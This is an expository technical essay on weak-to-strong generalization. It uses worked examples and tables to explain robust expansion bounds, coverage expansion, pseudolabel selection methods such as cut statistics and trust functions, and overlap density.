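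But the expansion condition has to become stricter in return, as two small graphs show. In both, one class contains 100 equally common covered reviews, 80 labeled correctly and 20 labeled wrongly, and each correctly labeled review has 50 neighbors. In the sparse graph, 49 of these neighbors are labeled correctly and 1 is labeled wrongly. In the mixed graph, 40 are labeled correctly and 10 are labeled wrongly. The links are spread evenly, so each wrongly labeled review has 4 correctly labeled neighbors in the sparse graph and 40 in the mixed one.

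Both graphs have excellent expansion in the ordinary sense. In the sparse graph, k correctly labeled reviews have k links to wrongly labeled ones. Each wrongly labeled review has at most 4 of these links, so the k reviews reach at least k/4 of the 20 wrongly labeled reviews. They therefore reach a share of at least k/80, which equals their own share of the 80 correctly labeled reviews, so the condition holds for any c below 1. The same calculation works for the mixed graph.

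A student that copies the supervisor on the sparse graph corrects nothing, even though expansion is nearly perfect. At every correctly labeled review, it gives 49 of the 50 neighbors the same label as the review, so it is 2%-robust there. All the expansion depends on the 2% of links where the labels differ, and 2% robustness allows those differences. On the mixed graph, a student that copied the supervisor would give 20% of the neighbors a different label, so a 2%-robust student could not copy it.

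Robust expansion excludes graphs like the sparse one. Lang and colleagues first define a graph with one node for each possible input. A link between neighbors x and x′ has the weight

w(x, x′) = P(x) · P(x′),

so links between common inputs count for more. For a set U of correctly labeled inputs, consider every set V that captures at least a share 1 − η of the total link weight on U. The η-robust neighborhood of U is measured by the smallest share of the wrongly labeled inputs that any such V contains. Robust expansion requires this share, instead of P(N(U) | B), to exceed c · P(U | G). In other words, even after someone deletes the least convenient η of the links, the set must still reach enough wrongly labeled inputs.

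On the two graphs, the condition holds for any c below the following values.

| | η = 0 | η = 1% | η = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse graph (2% of links lead to wrong labels) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mixed graph (20% of links lead to wrong labels) | 1 | 0.95 | 0.9 |

In the sparse graph at η = 2%, the correctly labeled reviews alone capture 98% of the weight, so V needs no wrongly labeled reviews. Kwok, Lau and Lee (2015) had already used this idea in *Improved Cheeger's Inequality and Analysis of Local Graph Partitioning using Vertex Expansion* to analyze methods for cutting a graph into parts. They measured the expansion of a set by the fewest outside nodes that capture half of the weight leaving it.

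With this change, Theorem 4.3 shows that both bounds hold with robust expansion in place of expansion and η-robustness in place of robustness. The proof is almost the same as the earlier one. A link is good if the student gives both ends the same label. If the student is η-robust on the set U, the good links carry at least 1 − η of the weight on U. The inputs at the other end of the good links therefore form one of the sets V in the definition, so they include more than c · P(U | G) of the wrongly labeled inputs. The student is right on all of these, and both bounds follow.

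The relaxation helps only to a limited extent, because a larger η makes more inputs count as robust but also lowers c, which is 1 − 5η on the mixed graph. If a student disagrees with its supervisor on 20% of inputs and gives a random neighbor a different label 1% of the time, no choice of η brings either bound below the supervisor's 20% error rate. If the labels differ only 0.1% of the time, η = 2% gives a bound of 16.3% from Theorem 4.1 and 8.1% from Theorem B.1. A real student may do much better, since Markov's inequality allows for the worst possible distribution of the inconsistencies, but a guarantee from average consistency alone requires a very consistent student.

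Low coverage makes this harder. The total link weight includes links to uncovered inputs, and most paraphrases of a review that contains "incredible" probably contain neither of the rule's words. In the real film reviews that Lang and colleagues used, the rule labels only 6% of the reviews and mislabels about 1% of all the reviews. If a review's neighbors had the same makeup as the whole dataset, robust expansion would reach zero at an η of about 1%, and c = 0.9 would require an η of about 0.1%. The theorem works with any symmetric neighborhood, so one can avoid this problem by counting only covered inputs as neighbors. But uncovered inputs then need links of their own, because a student can get them right only through their covered neighbors.

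### What would make a student robust?

The theorem applies to a student that is already robust and does not provide a way to train one. Wei and colleagues had built consistency into the training objective, while Lang and colleagues only sketch a method. It involves finding a neighborhood and a hypothesis class that expand together, then minimizing disagreement with the pseudolabels while keeping the student as robust as possible. The theorem also concerns error rates over the whole distribution, so the disagreement measured on a finite training set has to be close to the true rate. Standard results on generalization can show that it is.

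Reducing the error rate α of the weak labels does not always tighten a bound of this kind. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) uses the bound to justify a method that reduces α while preserving the distribution of the data. But at a fixed level of disagreement between the student and the weak labels, the term α(1 − 3c/2) increases as α falls whenever c is above 2/3. In that case, better labels tighten the bound only if disagreement falls too. It is reasonable to expect that it will, since a perfect student disagrees with the weak labels at exactly the rate α, for which Theorem 4.1 gives a bound of α(2 − 3c/2). New labels can also change c by changing which inputs are neighbors of wrongly labeled ones.

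In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) object that existing theory explains gains after the fact and gives little guidance on which labels to use. They trained a model to score each step of an argument about how switching off a gene affects a cell. Several automated labelers judged every step, and the researchers sorted the steps by whether the labelers agreed about the step itself and whether they agreed about its 20 nearest neighbors. On a type of cell left out of training, training on a balanced selection of 100,000 arguments gave an F1 score of about 64.5, compared with 64.0 for all 351,000.

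Chan and colleagues also looked at steps on which the labelers disagreed but whose neighbors they agreed about. These steps were poor training data on their own, but they improved results on the left-out cells when added to steps where the labelers agreed about both the step and its neighbors. This fits the view that reliable labels can support unreliable ones nearby. It doesn't test the theorem, because the researchers measured agreement among labelers, not the expansion of the data or the robustness of the student.

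They also extended Theorem B.1 to labels that vary in reliability, each with a known probability of being right. Their proof assumes that neighbors share a true label. Lang and colleagues don't need this as a separate assumption because they count only neighbors within one class, but mixed-class neighborhoods still affect their robustness term. If an input has neighbors in another class, a student that labels the input and all its neighbors correctly cannot be fully robust there, so the term penalizes even a perfect student.

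A student trained only to agree with its supervisor is not always robust. The bag-of-words classifier that copies the film rule gives "an incredible waste" and "a horrible waste" opposite labels, so it fails on the neighbors that matter. A linear classifier on a pretrained representation is more likely to be robust. If pretraining has placed paraphrases close together, the classifier gives them similar scores, and their labels differ only when the reviews are near the boundary between the classes. Lang and colleagues note a mathematical connection between neighborhood graphs and contrastive pretraining, which teaches a model to represent similar inputs similarly. They also cite experiments in which students with enough capacity to match their teacher still failed to do so, possibly because of how training searches for a solution. Both observations make robustness plausible, but neither shows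 that a given student is robust.

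## How can a student be right where its supervisor gave no label?

The review "a superb, moving film" contains neither of the film rule's two words, so the student gets no label for it. The paraphrase "an incredible, moving film" gets a correct label. A student that classifies both reviews the same way can be wrong about the first only if it also contradicts the label on the second. Training penalizes that contradiction, so labeled reviews can reduce the student's errors on unlabeled ones.

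Theorem 4.2 of Lang and colleagues uses this to bound the student's error on the uncovered inputs of one class. It relies on the same notions of neighbor, robustness and expansion as their theorem on correction, but links uncovered inputs to covered ones.

### Links to right labels and to wrong ones

Suppose one class has 100 equally common covered reviews. The supervisor labels 90 correctly and 10 wrongly, so α = 0.1. The student is fully robust and disagrees with 14 of these labels. Let u be the share of uncovered reviews that the student gets wrong.

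Assume first that any large enough share of the uncovered reviews has neighbors among at least the same share of the 90 correctly labeled ones. If the student is wrong on a share u of the uncovered reviews, it must also be wrong on at least 90u of their correctly labeled neighbors, and so disagree with the supervisor on each of those. The student and supervisor disagree on only 14 reviews, so u is at most 14/90, or about 15.6%.

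That calculation allows all 14 disagreements to be mistakes, although some of them are probably corrections. To count the corrections, assume that uncovered reviews expand in the same way to the 10 wrongly labeled ones. The student is right on a share 1 − u of the uncovered reviews, so it is also right on at least 10(1 − u) of the reviews that the supervisor mislabeled, and it disagrees there too. Together,

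90u + 10(1 − u) ≤ 14,

which gives u ≤ 5%. At this limit, 4.5 of the disagreements are mistakes and 9.5 are corrections.

Links to wrong labels improve the guarantee, though they don't help the student learn. They show how much a correct student has to disagree with its supervisor, which leaves less disagreement that could come from mistakes.

The two kinds of link can also have different rates of expansion, c_G to the correctly labeled inputs and c_B to the wrongly labeled ones. For a fully robust student, the same argument gives

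u ≤ [err(f, ỹ) − c_B·α] / [c_G(1 − α) − c_B·α].

When c_B = 0, this reduces to err(f, ỹ) / [c_G(1 − α)], the weaker bound that Lang and colleagues prove using only links to correct labels.

The proportion of the two kinds matters because the denominator has to be positive. Suppose α = 0.2, c_G = 0.2 and c_B = 0.9. A student that is wrong on every uncovered input must then disagree with the pseudolabels on at least 16% of covered inputs, while one that is right on every uncovered input must disagree on at least 18%. A student could therefore fit the pseudolabels better by being wrong on the uncovered inputs. The theorem gives no guarantee here because no fully robust student can meet its conditions.

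### The bound

When both rates equal c, the theorem states that the error on uncovered inputs is at most

[(1 − α)/(1 − 2α)] · P(f is not robust) + max{q, [err(f, ỹ) − cα] / [c(1 − 2α)]}.

The probability in the first term is taken over uncovered inputs. The parameter q allows for an isolated group of inputs of that size, on which the student may be wrong without affecting its fit to the labels. The theorem also requires the student's disagreement plus its non-robust share to be below c(1 − q − α), which excludes students that are wrong almost everywhere.

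For a fully robust student with α = 0.1, 14% disagreement and negligible q, the two bounds are as follows.

| Expansion c | Links to right and wrong labels | Links to right labels only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 15.6% |
| 0.9 | 6.9% | 17.3% |
| 0.7 | 12.5% | 22.2% |
| 0.5 | 22.5% | 31.1% |

Non-robust inputs raise the bound more here than they do among covered inputs. At α = 0.2, every 3% of non-robust inputs adds 4 percentage points to the bound, compared with 2 points in Theorem 4.1. The proof must count every non-robust uncovered input as an error.

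The bound also holds for students whose prediction on an input matches their predictions on most of its neighbors rather than all, if robust expansion replaces expansion. But this relaxation weakens the links to wrongly labeled inputs first, since there are fewer of them. Suppose each uncovered review's neighbors are exactly the covered reviews of its class, and 10% of those have wrong labels. If the student may predict differently on 1% of the neighbors, c_B is 0.9. If it may predict differently on 10%, those could be exactly the mislabeled ones, so c_B is 0 and only the weaker bound remains.

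Unlike the self-training theorem of Wei and colleagues, Theorem 4.2 sets no minimum coverage, because it compares fractions of the covered and uncovered inputs rather than counts. Low coverage still leaves fewer training examples, so the disagreement rate measured on them is a less reliable estimate of the true rate.

### The co-training guarantee as a special case

With c = 1, q = 0 and a fully robust student, the bound becomes

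(err(f, ỹ) − α) / (1 − 2α).

If α is 0.1 and the disagreement is 0.14, the error is at most 0.04/0.8 = 0.05, as in the first row of the table. Blum and Mitchell obtained this guarantee for two independent views.

To recover their setting, Lang and colleagues again count two web pages as neighbors when they have the same text, which is all the student reads. Because the text is independent of the incoming links within a class, any set of page texts makes up the same share of the uncovered faculty pages, the correctly labeled ones and the wrongly labeled ones. So if the student is wrong on 5% of the uncovered faculty pages, it is also wrong on 5% of each covered group. Theorem 4.2 extends this result to views that are only partly independent, where c is below 1, and to inputs that don't divide into views at all.

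### A student that learns only the two words

A bag-of-words student that puts weight only on "incredible" and "horrible" fits the labels perfectly, but it gives every uncovered review the same score.

Lang and colleagues trained such a student on real film reviews. They also trained a linear classifier on SentenceBERT representations of the reviews. The rule covered about 1,500 of the 25,000 training reviews. The table shows percent accuracy on test reviews, averaged over five runs for SentenceBERT.

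| Test reviews (share of all) | Rule | Bag of words | SentenceBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered, unfavorable (4%) | 89.5 | 89.5 | 95.5 |
| Covered, favorable (2%) | 67.1 | 67.1 | 69.1 |
| Uncovered, unfavorable (46%) | – | 100.0 | 85.8 |
| Uncovered, favorable (48%) | – | 0.0 | 74.9 |
| All | – | 50.1 | 81.8 |
| All, after training on true labels | – | 84.9 | 89.4 |

The bag-of-words student called every uncovered review negative, although the same kind of classifier reached 84.9% with true labels. The two students were less than 5 points apart when trained on true labels and more than 30 points apart when trained on the rule's labels. The larger gap came mainly from how far the labels spread, and much less from how well each student could classify reviews in principle.

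The theorem explains the failure by the student's lack of robustness. Suppose a student never disagrees with its supervisor. If it were robust on a set of uncovered inputs larger than q, that set would expand to covered inputs and force a disagreement. So where the expansion conditions hold, a copying student can be robust on at most a share 2q of the uncovered inputs. The bag-of-words student in the film example lacks this robustness, since adding "incredible" to a favorable review changes its answer from negative to positive.

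SentenceBERT makes it harder for a linear classifier to separate "superb" from "incredible". However, the student was 11 points less accurate on uncovered favorable reviews than on unfavorable ones, and its accuracy on the favorable ones had a standard deviation of almost 5 points between runs.

### Training and test data that do not overlap

Coverage expansion is closely related to domain adaptation, where a model learns from labeled data in a source domain and must work in a different target domain. Here the covered reviews are the source and the uncovered reviews are the target.

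Importance weighting is a common remedy for a change of domain. If a kind of review is twice as common in the target as in the source, each training example of that kind counts double. This works only if the source contains examples of that kind. Every covered review contains "incredible" or "horrible", so no choice of weights can represent a review with neither word. The neighborhoods make up for this by connecting inputs that differ in wording but have the same label.

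Lang and colleagues compare their condition with an older measure from domain adaptation, the FΔF distance. Roughly, this distance is small if every function in the hypothesis class makes mistakes about equally often in the source and the target. A low error in the source then implies a low error in the target. The distance is not small for the bag-of-words class, because the copying student is wrong on roughly 18% of the covered reviews and half of the uncovered ones. They suggest, without a formal proof, that the distance is small when the data expand well and every function in the class is robust. In their own bound, only the student that training selects has to be robust.

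Theorem 4.2 uses only direct links between neighbors, so it gives no guarantee for an uncovered input without a covered neighbor. One could define neighborhoods more broadly, but the student would then have to be consistent across more distant inputs. Cai and colleagues extended their own theory to cases where a third, unlabeled dataset connects the source to the target. They also adapted consistency-based training methods to domain adaptation, with significant improvements.

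A supervisor that labels every input may still label those from a shifted domain badly. Jeon and colleagues had supervisors label images from a different distribution than the one the supervisors had learned from. On ImageNet-C, which applies corruptions to ordinary photographs, the student did worse than its supervisor in 11 of 19 cases. Discarding some of those labels and relying on the student to fill the gaps might have worked better.

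### Which pseudolabels to keep

Discarding doubtful pseudolabels lowers the error rate α among the rest, but leaves the discarded inputs uncovered. Whether this helps depends on the links that remain between covered and uncovered inputs. For a robust student that is right everywhere, disagreement with the pseudolabels equals α. With α = 0.2 and c = 0.9, the bound on its uncovered error is 3.7%. If selection halves α and leaves c unchanged, the bound falls to 1.4%. If selection halves α but also lowers c to 0.5, because the uncovered inputs have lost many of their covered neighbors, the bound rises to 12.5%.

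*Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision* (Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag, 2022) found that training on every available pseudolabel was nearly always worse than training on a selection. Its method, the cut statistic, links each pseudolabeled example to its 20 nearest neighbors in a pretrained representation. It adds up the links to neighbors with a different pseudolabel, giving closer neighbors more weight, and compares the total with the one expected from random labels. The student trains only on the examples whose pseudolabels conflict least with those of their neighbors. On benchmark tasks, this raised the student's accuracy by up to 19 percentage points.

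The selection usually relied on the same pretrained representation as the student. If the student had already corrected the same wrong labels during training, removing them first would have made no difference. The gains therefore suggest that students correct fewer errors than their representations would allow. However, the researchers chose how much data to keep by measuring accuracy on a validation set with true labels. The method also can't detect errors that occur in clusters, such as a rule's mistakes on all sarcastic reviews, because the neighboring examples have the same wrong label.

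*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* shows that selecting labels too strictly can hurt the student. The supervisor answered each mathematics problem ten times, and its most frequent answer became the pseudolabel if it occurred often enough. Stricter thresholds always gave more accurate labels, but beyond some point the student got worse. The average difficulty of the remaining problems had fallen from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the share of counting and probability problems had fallen from 10.8% to 4.3%.

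In a second stage, the researchers recovered some of the discarded problems by having the first-stage student answer them. They added the answers it gave consistently to the training set for a fresh copy of the strong model. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model supervised a 70-billion-parameter one, accuracy on grade-school problems was 75.2% without selection, 80.3% with it and 81.5% after the second stage. Most of the gain came from cleaner labels, and a smaller part from recovering discarded problems.

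### Trust functions

Both of these methods judge a label by its neighbors or by how often the supervisor repeats it. *Trust Functions*, from June 2026, uses the supervisor's internal state instead. When the supervisor finishes an answer, a small neural network takes the supervisor's last-layer activations at the final token and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. The network learns to do this from a dataset with true labels, then scores the supervisor's answers on a dataset without them. The student trains only on the answers with the highest scores.

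The researchers gave every method the same number of training examples to isolate the effect of selection. For the two mathematics tasks, the AIME competition and the MATH benchmark, they also balanced difficulty when sampling. The table shows some of the resulting accuracies in percent, where "Random" means randomly chosen pseudolabels.

| Task, supervisor and student | No training | Random | Trusted | True labels |
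|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| General knowledge, OLMo 2 1B to 13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| AIME, Qwen3 1.7B to 8B | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| MATH, Gemma 3 1B to Llama 3.1 8B | 45.8 | 43.0 | 51.1 | 51.7 |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo 2 1B to 13B | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

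The benefit of selection varied widely. Without it, training hurt Llama on MATH, and with it, Llama gained a lot. On AIME, selection added less than a point over random pseudolabels. On general knowledge, the trusted labels were statistically indistinguishable from true labels for five of eight students, better for one and worse for two. On chess, the larger OLMo students did far worse with trusted labels than with true labels.

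The chess results for Qwen are the most surprising, because the supervisor solved only 6.9% of the puzzles. Theorem 4.2 requires α below 1/2, and this supervisor is far outside that range. Yet 95% of the 50,000 selected moves were correct.

The 14B student did better with these moves than with true labels, but the two training sets contained different puzzles. When the researchers kept the selected puzzles and replaced the supervisor's moves with the official solutions, accuracy was 43.6%, close to the original 44.1%. So the advantage over true labels came mostly from the choice of puzzles.

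The selected puzzles were also easier than average, which had seemed harmful in mathematics. To separate the effect of difficulty from that of label quality, the researchers drew random pseudolabeled puzzles with the same distribution of difficulty. Training on these puzzles helped the two smaller students they tested but lowered the 14B student's accuracy from 38.1% to 35.9%. Losing hard puzzles therefore hurt the 14B student, but selection still helped it because the labels were much cleaner.

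How well a trust function transfers depends on how different the new data are. The usual measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On multiple-choice questions, the average AUC was

- 0.82 when the function learned from the same benchmark,
- 0.92 when it learned from MMLU, a different and much larger set of multiple-choice questions,
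- 0.56 when it learned from chess puzzles.

The improvement in the second case probably reflects the amount of data, since MMLU provided about 100,000 labeled questions, while most of the individual benchmarks provided 1,000 to 10,000. The AUC also varied widely between benchmarks. With the OLMo supervisor, it was almost 1 on three of the five but only 0.69 on questions about social situations, where a quarter of the selected labels were wrong. A trust function can therefore handle new questions in a familiar format, but one trained on chess is nearly useless for judging answers to general-knowledge questions.

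Someone without true labels would also have to decide how many pseudolabels to keep. In the general-knowledge tests, the researchers kept as many as the supervisor had correct answers, up to 2,000, but counting correct answers requires the true labels. As an alternative, they used 3,000 labeled chess puzzles to find the lowest score threshold at which an upper estimate of the error rate stayed within 10%. This threshold kept 16.1% of the remaining puzzles, and the actual error rate among them was below 10%. However, the formal guarantee applies only to a threshold fixed in advance. When the researchers corrected for trying 3,000 thresholds, the lowest upper estimate was about 15%, so none qualified.

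A trust function ranks examples only by how likely the supervisor's answer is to be right. An example can also be useful because it contains both a cue the supervisor can use and a harder one that only the student can use. Selecting for that overlap requires a different method.

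## What can a student learn from inputs with both easy and hard cues?

The review "A horrible film. I checked my watch every ten minutes." contains an easy cue, "horrible", and a harder one, the watch. A supervisor that recognizes only plain words of praise and blame labels it negative because of "horrible". A student that understands more of the text can learn from this label that checking one's watch is a bad sign. It can then correctly classify a review that says only "I checked my watch every ten minutes", where the supervisor could only guess.

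Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, propose that this is how students often surpass their supervisors. They divide inputs into three kinds:

- easy-only inputs, with a pattern that the supervisor can use,
- hard-only inputs, with a pattern that only the student can use,
- overlap inputs, with both.

Shin (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through a Data-Centric Lens*, defines overlap density as the proportion of overlap inputs in a dataset.

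In the mathematical model, each input is a list of numbers in two parts, x = [x_easy, x_hard]. If a pattern is missing, its part is all zeros. The supervisor labels every input, unlike the film rule, but its label depends only on x_easy. Its error rate is ε₁ on inputs with an easy pattern and ε₂ on hard-only inputs, where ε₁ is assumed to be much smaller than ε₂.

### An example with counts

In this invented example, a supervisor labels 1,000 reviews, half of them favorable. It correctly labels 95% of the reviews that have an easy cue and half of the rest. A student trains on these labels, and we test the student and the supervisor on 1,000 new reviews with the same makeup.

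| Kind of review | Number | Supervisor right | Student right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy-only | 400 | 380 | 380 |
| Overlap | 200 | 190 | 190 |
| Hard-only | 400 | 200 | 360 |
| All | 1,000 | 770 | 930 |

The overlap density is 20%, and the whole gain of 16 percentage points is on hard-only reviews. The student must have learned the hard cues from the 200 overlap reviews, 190 of which have correct labels. The easy-only reviews don't contain those cues, and the student couldn't have learned them from the hard-only training reviews. If the labels on those reviews are effectively random, every student disagrees with about half of them, however accurate it is.

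If we replaced the overlap reviews with easy-only ones, the supervisor would still get 770 right, but the student could not learn the hard cues from the labels. If all 1,000 reviews were overlap reviews, the supervisor would get 950 right, and the student would have no hard-only reviews to improve on. A large gain therefore needs overlap inputs in training and hard-only inputs in the test.

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) gives separate evidence that easy examples alone don't teach hard tasks well. It compared language models on six benchmarks, with questions sorted into ten levels of difficulty. Training helped less the further apart the training and test questions were in difficulty, whether the training questions were easier or harder than the test questions.

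### The formal result

Shin and colleagues adapt the expansion theorem on pseudolabel correction. Within one class, they require (c, q)-expansion from correctly labeled overlap inputs to wrongly labeled hard-only inputs. The theorem also assumes that ε₂ is at most 1/2, and that the student disagrees with its supervisor or fails to be robust on at most a share 1 − q − ε₁ of overlap inputs. Then

err(f, y) ≤ err(f, ỹ) + ε₂ − 2cε₂(1 − d − r).

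Both error rates are for hard-only inputs. Among correctly labeled overlap inputs, d is the share on which the student disagrees with the label and r is the share on which it isn't robust.

The student in the table disagrees with half of the hard-only labels. Suppose it keeps all the correct overlap labels, is fully robust on those reviews, and c is 0.8. The bound on its hard-only error is then 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.2, or 20%. Its actual error is 10%, and the supervisor's is 50%. For a student that is right everywhere, the bound is 2ε₂(1 − c), which proves a gain over the supervisor only if c is above 1/2.

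A companion theorem covers supervisors that abstain on hard-only inputs. If the student is fully robust and q is negligible, the student's error on those inputs is at most its disagreement with the overlap labels, divided by c(1 − ε₁). With 5% disagreement, ε₁ = 5% and c = 0.9, the bound is 5.8%.

Overlap density doesn't appear in either bound. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) credits Shin and colleagues with proving that the gain can be expressed as a function of overlap density, but the connection is indirect. The theorems compare shares of each kind of input, so doubling the number of overlap inputs affects the bounds only if it also changes c. The number matters in a separate, informal argument about finite data, because the student can learn the hard pattern only from overlap inputs. By that argument, a dataset of 10,000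 inputs with 10% overlap gives the student more to learn from than one of 1,000 inputs with 50% overlap, since it contains 1,000 overlap inputs rather than 500.

What the student learns also depends on which hard cues the overlap inputs contain. If overlap reviews mention people checking their watches but never people walking out, they probably have no neighbors among the hard-only reviews whose only cue is a walkout. This lowers c, and adding more reviews about watches won't raise it.

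### Why learn the hard cue at all?

In an overlap review, the easy cue is enough to predict the supervisor's label, so a student could fit all these labels by copying the supervisor and never learn the hard cue. Shin and colleagues assume that a student with the capacity to learn the hard pattern will do so, which seems to me the weakest step in the informal account. The theorem addresses this problem through r. A student that relies on "horrible" changes its answer when the word is removed, so it isn't robust on those reviews.

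Training may still put some weight on the hard cue. An L2 penalty, for example, spreads weight over cues that occur together, as it did with "incredible" and "superb". *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) analyzes in detail how gradient descent learns from data with easy and hard cues.

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) instead models a student that already has the hard ability from pretraining on many related tasks and learns an easier, specialized skill from the supervisor's labels. Overlap inputs then don't have to teach the hard ability, but too much training on the supervisor's labels can make the student forget it. I expect a pretrained language model to rely on both pretraining and overlap inputs. It may already represent the idea of boredom and need overlap reviews only to connect boredom with a negative label.

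### Finding overlap inputs without true labels

Real data don't come divided into easy and hard parts, so Shin and colleagues estimate the three groups in two steps.

1. They take the supervisor's confidence in each label and sort the inputs by it. A change-point method, which looks for a shift in the statistics of a sequence, sets a threshold. Inputs below the threshold count as hard-only.
2. They compare each remaining input with all the hard-only inputs and keep the highest similarity as its overlap score. A second change point separates overlap inputs, which have high scores, from easy-only ones.

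In the theory, similarity is the absolute value of the inner product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. Suppose a hard-only input is (0, 2), an easy-only input is (3, 0) and an overlap input is (3, 2). The similarity to the hard-only input is 3·0 + 0·2 = 0 for the easy-only input and 3·0 + 2·2 = 4 for the overlap input. In the main experiments, the researchers used cosine similarity between a network's last-layer activations, after trying several alternatives.

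Noise makes the groups harder to separate. For Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each of d coordinates, let m be the squared length of the average hard pattern. The average scores of the two groups, measured against a hard-only input of the same class, differ by m. An easy-only input scores at least as high as an overlap input with probability at most

exp(−min{3m² / (16dσ⁴ + 18σ²m), m / (8σ²)}).

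The researchers' synthetic data has 40 coordinates and a noise variance of 5, so this limit falls below 10% only when m is above about 150. If the hard pattern is spread evenly over 20 coordinates, its average size in each must be about 2.7, compared with a noise standard deviation of 2.2.

The first step can also misclassify real data. If a review contains both "horrible" and "incredible", the supervisor may have low confidence, and the method would count the review as hard-only even though it has two easy cues.

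### Choosing between data sources

The same detector can help decide where to collect more unlabeled data. Shin and colleagues treat this as a bandit problem, in which one repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. They first draw a batch from every source. In each later round, they calculate for each source

estimated overlap density + √(2 log T / n),

where T is the total number of rounds and n is the number of times they have already drawn from that source. They draw the next batch from the source with the highest value, have the supervisor label it, run the detector and update the estimate. The square root favors sources with few draws so far, since their estimates are the least certain.

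Suppose two sources have overlap densities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the detector makes no mistakes. Over 25 rounds, the rule draws 21 batches from the better source and 4 from the worse one, so the collected data have an overlap density of about 77%, compared with about 50% if sources were chosen at random. With K sources, the average overlap density after t rounds falls short of the best source's by at most order √(K log T / t).

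### Tests on synthetic data

The researchers tested the mechanism on synthetic data, where they knew in advance which of the three groups each input belonged to. They generated inputs with 20 easy and 20 hard coordinates and set the hard ones to zero for the supervisor. Both models were logistic regressions. The dataset had 100 easy-only and 100 hard-only inputs, and the researchers increased the number of overlap inputs in steps of 5. They trained the student only on the overlap inputs.

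As the number of overlap inputs (those with both easy and hard cues) grew, the student improved most on hard-only inputs, where the supervisor was no better than chance. The student started below the supervisor on the other two types, but nearly caught up on easy-only inputs and overtook it on overlap inputs. Adding easy-only or hard-only inputs instead produced no such gain.

The researchers then replaced up to 30% of the overlap inputs with others, to imitate mistakes by the detector. Hard-only replacements had nearly random labels, so the student needed many more examples. Easy-only replacements did little harm at lower shares. At 30% they did a lot, because the student came to rely too much on the easy features, which supports the worry about shortcuts.

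### Three regimes on real data

In the language-model tests, Qwen1.5 (0.5 billion parameters) supervised Llama 3 (8 billion) on 19 datasets. The researchers trained only a linear classifier on the student's features. They also tested rule-based supervision on 9 datasets, with a label model as the supervisor and a four-layer neural network as the student. For each dataset, they fixed the training set size and varied the share of detected overlap inputs from 0% to 100%.

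Accuracy generally rose with that share. Shin and colleagues describe three regimes. With low overlap, the student does worse than its supervisor. With medium overlap, it matches the supervisor or does slightly better, and with high overlap it approaches a student trained on true labels. For each regime, they chose one example dataset per type of supervision. The counts below are averages over 20 runs.

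| Dataset | Regime | Easy-only | Hard-only | Overlap | Overlap density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuaRTz (language model) | Low | 302 | 185 | 347 | 42% |
| DREAM (language model) | Medium | 261 | 777 | 1,504 | 59% |
| Amazon reviews (language model) | High | 744 | 407 | 3,850 | 77% |
| CDR (rules) | Low | 191 | 2,916 | 1,108 | 26% |
| IMDb (rules) | Medium | 630 | 4,885 | 4,485 | 45% |
| Commercials (rules) | High | 2,216 | 6,773 | 23,077 | 72% |

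Within each type of supervision, density increases with the regime. But QuaRTz has a density of 42%, higher than several other language datasets, including PAWS at 13%. It stands out for having only 347 overlap inputs, the fewest of the 19 datasets. The detector was also unstable on some data, and on IMDb the number of overlap inputs had a standard deviation of 2,621 between runs.

The regimes are hard to test because Shin and colleagues partly define them by the result. When a student doesn't gain, they attribute it either to too few overlap inputs or to a noisy detector, so a dataset without a gain doesn't count against the mechanism. On Anthropic's data about which chatbot answers people prefer, there was hardly any gap to recover because even the student trained on true labels reached only about 52%.

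A simpler explanation for the upward trend could be more accurate labels. Raising the share of overlap inputs removes other inputs, including the hard-only ones, on which the supervisor has low confidence. The remaining labels are therefore probably more accurate, which helps the student with or without hard cues. One could separate the two effects by comparing overlap inputs with equally many easy-only inputs whose labels are just as accurate. The experiments tested easy-only training only on synthetic data.

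The source-selection test used two artificial sources made from each language dataset, with detected overlap densities of 0.9 and 0.1. On Amazon reviews and DREAM, the selection rule led to slightly better students than random choice. On Amazon reviews, accuracy stayed between roughly 90% and 91.5% for both methods over all 25 rounds, while training only on the detected overlap inputs gave about 92%. Because the same detector was used to create the sources and to choose between them, the test doesn't show how much real sources differ.

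The trend also appeared, with more noise, when the student was XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. It also held when a neural network detected the overlap inputs and XGBoost trained on them. Shin and colleagues take this as evidence that overlap is a property of the data. But both cases used the same supervisor, and which cues count as easy depends on the supervisor.

### Overlap inputs as neighbors

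In the theorem of Shin and colleagues, correct labels extend from overlap inputs to neighboring hard-only inputs, but the theorem doesn't specify what makes two inputs neighbors. A natural choice, which goes beyond their paper, is to pair an overlap input with any hard-only input that has the same hard part. The review that contains "horrible" and mentions the checked watch is then a neighbor of the review that mentions only the watch. A student is robust on this pair if removing the easy cue doesn't change its answer.

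This is close to co-training, with the easy part as the supervisor's view and the hard part as the student's. But a student that reads the whole review can take the shortcut, which co-training prevents by never giving the student the supervisor's view.

Expansion also explains how a student can correct a wrong label when the easy cue is misleading, as in "an incredible waste of two hours". Correctly labeled paraphrases can override the wrong label. The overlap model includes such mistakes in ε₁ but doesn't explain why the student would correct them.

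Measuring expansion requires a neighborhood and enough true labels to know which pseudolabels are wrong. Estimating overlap density requires only the supervisor's confidence and a measure of similarity, so it is easier to use when collecting data. However, the estimate doesn't give a value for c, so it can't guarantee a gain.

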